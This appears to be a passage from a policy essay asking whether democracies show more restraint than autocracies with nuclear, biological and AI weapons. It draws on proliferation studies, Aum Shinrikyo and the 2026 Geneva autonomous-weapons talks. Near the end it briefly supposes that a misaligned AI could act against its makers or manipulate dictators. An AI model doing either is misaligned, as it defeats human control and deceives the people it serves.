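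The hydrogen bomb is a harder case for defenders of democracy because the government asked for expert advice in time and then rejected it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to rush to build a weapon that could be a thousand times as powerful. All eight who attended the meeting opposed a crash programme. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The commissioners voted three to two against it. Truman ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January 1950, reportedly after a seven-minute meeting in which he asked whether the Russians could build one.

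Publicity made restraint harder in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. A senator mentioned the secret debate on television in November 1949, and much of the pressure that followed favoured building the bomb. Matthew Kroenig argues more generally that voters and interest groups can push democracies towards nuclear weapons, which have been popular with the public in France, India and Pakistan.

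An open society's restraint can fail to reassure a secretive rival even when it is sincere. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building one, because Stalin would have seen it as a trick or as stupidity. Sakharov was probably right, since Soviet officials did treat Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons as a trick.

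American decisions about the two weapons also weaken the case that regime type explains restraint. The same democracy gave up biological weapons under Nixon, who believed they added little to American power, and rushed to build the hydrogen bomb under Truman, who believed it might add a great deal.

### South Africa, Libya and other reversals

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then dismantled them all. It did both under apartheid, when most of its people could not vote for the national government. It had completed six bombs and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs only in 1993.

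His reasons were mostly political. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs stood in the way of better relations with the West. Many observers also suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a future black one. Small groups built and later dismantled the arsenal without public debate.

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up a much less successful programme in December 2003, after trying for more than thirty years to get a bomb. He wanted to escape sanctions, and by then American troops had overthrown Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Western agents had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Rebels supported by NATO air power overthrew and killed Gaddafi in 2011.

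The Wilson Center observed that, within about a decade, two dictators who had ended their nuclear programmes lost power and were killed, so authoritarian leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping their own programmes. Elected leaders who give up a weapon and later lose office can usually expect to retire safely.

The wider record of abandoned nuclear weapons programmes does not show more restraint in either type of regime. By one widely used set of dates, eight countries pursued a bomb and stopped before they had one. Three were democracies when they stopped (Argentina, Australia and Brazil) and five were autocracies (Egypt, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan). But several of the autocracies stopped under heavy foreign pressure, and Iraq stopped after losing a war.

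### A private weapons programme in Japan

Democracies can also fail by leaving private groups alone. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, built laboratories in Japan and recruited young scientists to make biological and chemical weapons. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax made nobody ill, as far as investigators could tell, and the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. Members then used the nerve gas sarin to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

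Aum's legal status as a religious corporation gave it some protection in Japan, and memories of the persecution of religions before 1945 made the police reluctant to investigate one. Neighbours complained about smells and dying plants near its main compound. In 1989, members murdered a lawyer who was working against the movement, along with his wife and baby son, but the police did not solve the crime until after the subway attack.

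A police state would probably have raided Aum Shinrikyo's compound sooner. But Aum also had thousands of followers in Russia in the early 1990s and bought a military helicopter there, so a weak state with a recent authoritarian past offered it opportunities too. The case resembles a weakest-link risk in AI, because one group was enough to cause harm even though millions of other Japanese citizens did nothing dangerous with chemistry. The damage was limited because sarin is difficult to make well and does not reproduce.

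### What the statistics show

Individual cases are easy to choose selectively, so political scientists have compared all countries since the Second World War. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided the path to a bomb into exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models to estimate the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it hasn't already, and multinomial logit to estimate how each factor changes the odds of being at one stage rather than another. Economic development, outside threats, the lack of a powerful protector and weak ties to the world economy were all strongly associated with proliferation. Singh and Way found no clear effect of democracy, measured with a standard index of political institutions, on whether countries explored or pursued a weapon.

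Jo and Gartzke (2007) coded the programmes independently and reached a similar result, finding that democracy had a negligible effect on whether states pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

In *Making it Personal*, a draft of their 2014 article, Way and Weeks (2012) argue that such studies missed an effect by grouping all autocracies together. They separate personalist dictatorships, where one leader dominates the party, the army and the government, from autocracies where others can still restrain or remove the ruler. They measure this with an index of eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces. Stalin and Mao count as personalist, but their successors Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not.

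Their sample runs from 1946 to 2009 and covers up to 188 countries in the main models, with nearly 8,000 observations of one country in one year. They ran every test with both earlier sets of programme dates:

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years personalist regimes spent pursuing a bomb | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Share of years all other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
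| Odds of pursuing in a given year, compared with other regimes | 5.0 times | 6.1 times |
| Chance of starting a programme in a given year, compared with other regimes | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The odds in the third row come from logistic regression, a method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The regression excludes countries with very small economies and adjusts for a country's military resources, income and number of neighbours. Odds five times as high would raise a 2 percent chance to about 9 percent.

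The fourth row better shows which countries decide to build a bomb, since a badly run dictatorship might spend many years pursuing one because it keeps failing. Libya pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003. Suppose an ordinary country has a 0.2 percent chance of starting a programme each year, or about 4 percent over 20 years. A personalist dictatorship with three times the yearly chance would have about an 11 percent chance over those 20 years.

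Non-personalist autocracies did not differ clearly from democracies. Their estimated odds of pursuing a bomb were 1.5 to 1.9 times as high, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Earlier studies could have missed the effect of personalist rule by grouping all autocracies together. If a third of autocracies were personalist and spent 7 percent of their years pursuing a bomb, while the rest matched democracies at 2.1 percent, the average for all autocracies would be 3.7 percent. With so few cases, the gap between 3.7 and 2.1 percent is hard to detect.

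Way and Weeks also criticise earlier studies for controlling for things that regime type itself causes, such as how often a country gets into conflicts. This is like measuring the effect of education on income while holding occupation fixed, even though education raises income largely by leading to better jobs. They instead controlled for the number of neighbouring countries, which regime type does not affect. The result also held when they used several measures of conflict, and when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

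Way and Weeks's *Making It Personal* (2014) attributes the result to personalist dictators' need for security and lack of constraints. Such a ruler fears his own generals. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication between senior officers so tightly that they could hardly plan or train together. Nuclear weapons can protect the ruler from foreign enemies while leaving the new military power with scientists, who are less likely than soldiers to overthrow him. Nobody at home can stop him from funding a nuclear programme, and North Korea continued its own in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

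### How much weight the statistics can bear

Seventeen programme starts are very few. Only four of the eight estimates for starting a programme are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the other four narrowly miss it.

*Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell, 2016) tested 31 variables that earlier research had linked to proliferation. It checked whether each result held across many combinations of other variables, and whether a model fitted to some cases could predict others. Most of the variables did not explain the existing pattern well, and even more failed to improve predictions. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) had already warned that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous. For example, some researchers date the start of South Africa's programme to 1971 and others to 1974.

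Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, agree with most of Bell's criticism and add that the observations are not independent, since a country's policy one year strongly affects its policy the next. They explain restraint differently, arguing that since the 1970s governments have generally abandoned nuclear weapons when they embraced the global economy, because leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment have more to lose from sanctions. This could apply to dictators as well as elected leaders. South Korea's President Park Chung-hee, for example, turned the country's economy towards exports in 1964 while ruling as an autocrat. Solingen and Malnight also note that trade figures are a poor measure of which political coalition is in charge.

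The causes of proliferation may also have changed. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that most studies assume the same factors mattered in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to get. Yukawa found that leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons between 1945 and 2000, so some of the apparent effect of institutions could come from the leaders themselves.

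These figures have a more basic problem as a defence of democracy. Way and Weeks's main models start in 1946 and drop countries once they have the bomb, so they leave out the United States, the first country to build nuclear weapons and the only one to use them. Their list of acquisition dates covers ten countries, five of which were democracies when they acquired the bomb: the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. The effect of personalist rule remains when the models include years of possession, but this does not show that democracies were restrained, since five of them still acquired the bomb.

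The statistics do support a distinction between kinds of autocracy. One with a ruling party that can overrule its leader may behave more like a democracy than like a personal dictatorship. How China is classified therefore matters. Way and Weeks did not treat China as personalist under Jiang, but Xi Jinping has gathered much more power than Jiang had, and in 2018 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

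### Keeping and breaking treaties

Democracies have a better record on treaties. Steven Miller and Scott Sagan, cited by Way and Weeks, find that democracies' commitments are more durable once they join the NPT. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has formally found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six had autocratic governments when the breaches occurred. Romania's came to light because the government that followed the 1989 revolution reported what the Communist dictatorship had done.

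South Korea comes closest to a democratic exception. In 2000, scientists at a state laboratory enriched a tiny amount of uranium without telling inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The government disclosed this in 2004, and the agency's board expressed concern but did not find the country in breach.

Some of the gap in treaty violations comes from which states sign. India and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, so they could not violate it. A democracy that wants a forbidden weapon may stay out of the treaty, while an autocracy may join and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that it is hard to tell whether the treaty changes behaviour, because membership was not random and we cannot observe what would have happened without the treaty.

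Democracies also leave treaties, though usually in the open. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the ban on anti-personnel landmines because they feared a Russian attack. They abandoned their commitment under a serious threat, but Russia knew they were doing so. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors could follow the delay year by year. Syria joined the convention in 2013, claimed to have given up its chemical weapons and went on using them.

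Openness can also lead a country to resist inspection. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because they might expose drug companies' trade secrets. A democracy therefore helped leave the treaty, which the Soviet Union had violated, without a way to check compliance.

### What carries over to AI

Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order because the government owned the laboratories. Private companies develop the leading AI models in both the United States and China, so ending a line of AI research would require restraining several companies that want to continue.

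Those companies have customers too, whereas anthrax had no commercial market. If fear of losing trade secrets helped to defeat inspections in 2001, an industry that earns most of its money from the dangerous technology itself will probably resist much harder. That counts against pluralism, since companies in a democracy can lobby and sue. But an autocrat who expects AI to make his country rich and powerful also has a strong motive to continue. Judging by Truman and Nixon, how valuable leaders think AI is may be a better predictor of their restraint than how they came to power.

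Limits on AI would probably be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons and easier to verify than limits on biological weapons. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which inspectors can find and whose power use they can measure. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, much as the same fermentation tanks can grow vaccines or weapons. South Africa's nuclear disarmament would also be hard to copy with AI. Inspectors spent about two years comparing the country's records with the uranium it still had, but a government that promised to delete a model could keep a copy on a few disks.

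The largest difference between these weapons and AI is that a misaligned AI could act against its own makers, while nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly because people might use or mishandle them. In principle this makes restraint easier, because even a ruler who would gladly threaten others with a weapon doesn't want an AI to overthrow him. But he has to believe that the danger is real, and officials like those who covered up the Sverdlovsk accident might not tell him about it.

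The closest parallel in nuclear history to losing control of AI is the physicist Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A few of his colleagues calculated that it could not, and the project went on. Nobody outside the project could check their work, although everybody on Earth had a stake in the answer. They were right, and the physics was simple enough for them to be fairly confident. AI developers have no comparable calculation to show that a powerful system will stay under control.

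Way and Weeks's explanation applies to AI better than their numbers do. If personalist dictators like weapons that need few soldiers, they should like AI even more. Harari considers these same rulers the easiest for an AI to manipulate. Fear of losing power may make some of them wary of AI, but the nuclear record suggests that this fear can also lead rulers to seek dangerous technology. Such rulers have often been bad at building nuclear weapons. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) notes that some came close and others failed spectacularly. They could buy or download an AI system instead of building one.

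### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

The current test of restraint concerns weapons that use AI to choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the talks broke down on 21 November after Russia objected. The conference then agreed on a weaker mandate to draw up "by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

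More than 100 states had wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and hoped to negotiate a treaty within a year. All seven are democracies, which mildly supports the idea that open societies favour restraint, but none is a major military power, so they would give up little under a ban.

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down agreement to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia and the United States, an autocracy and a democracy with large armed forces, therefore both resisted binding rules, while smaller democracies asked for them. This fits the American record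 with hydrogen and biological weapons, where a weapon's expected military value mattered more than the form of government. However, this is only one negotiation, and American policy might have been different under another president.

The convention's consensus rule also lets the most reluctant country block a decision for everyone, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, at least one would object 72 percent of the time. The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny.

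States that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A similar ban could bind the countries least likely to build dangerous autonomous weapons and leave the most capable countries free to keep developing them.

Any delay matters because military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy, as humanitarian groups warned in *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the effort to set rules as stalled. Experts now have two years to draw up a text, and the Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to be operating about a year before they are due to finish.
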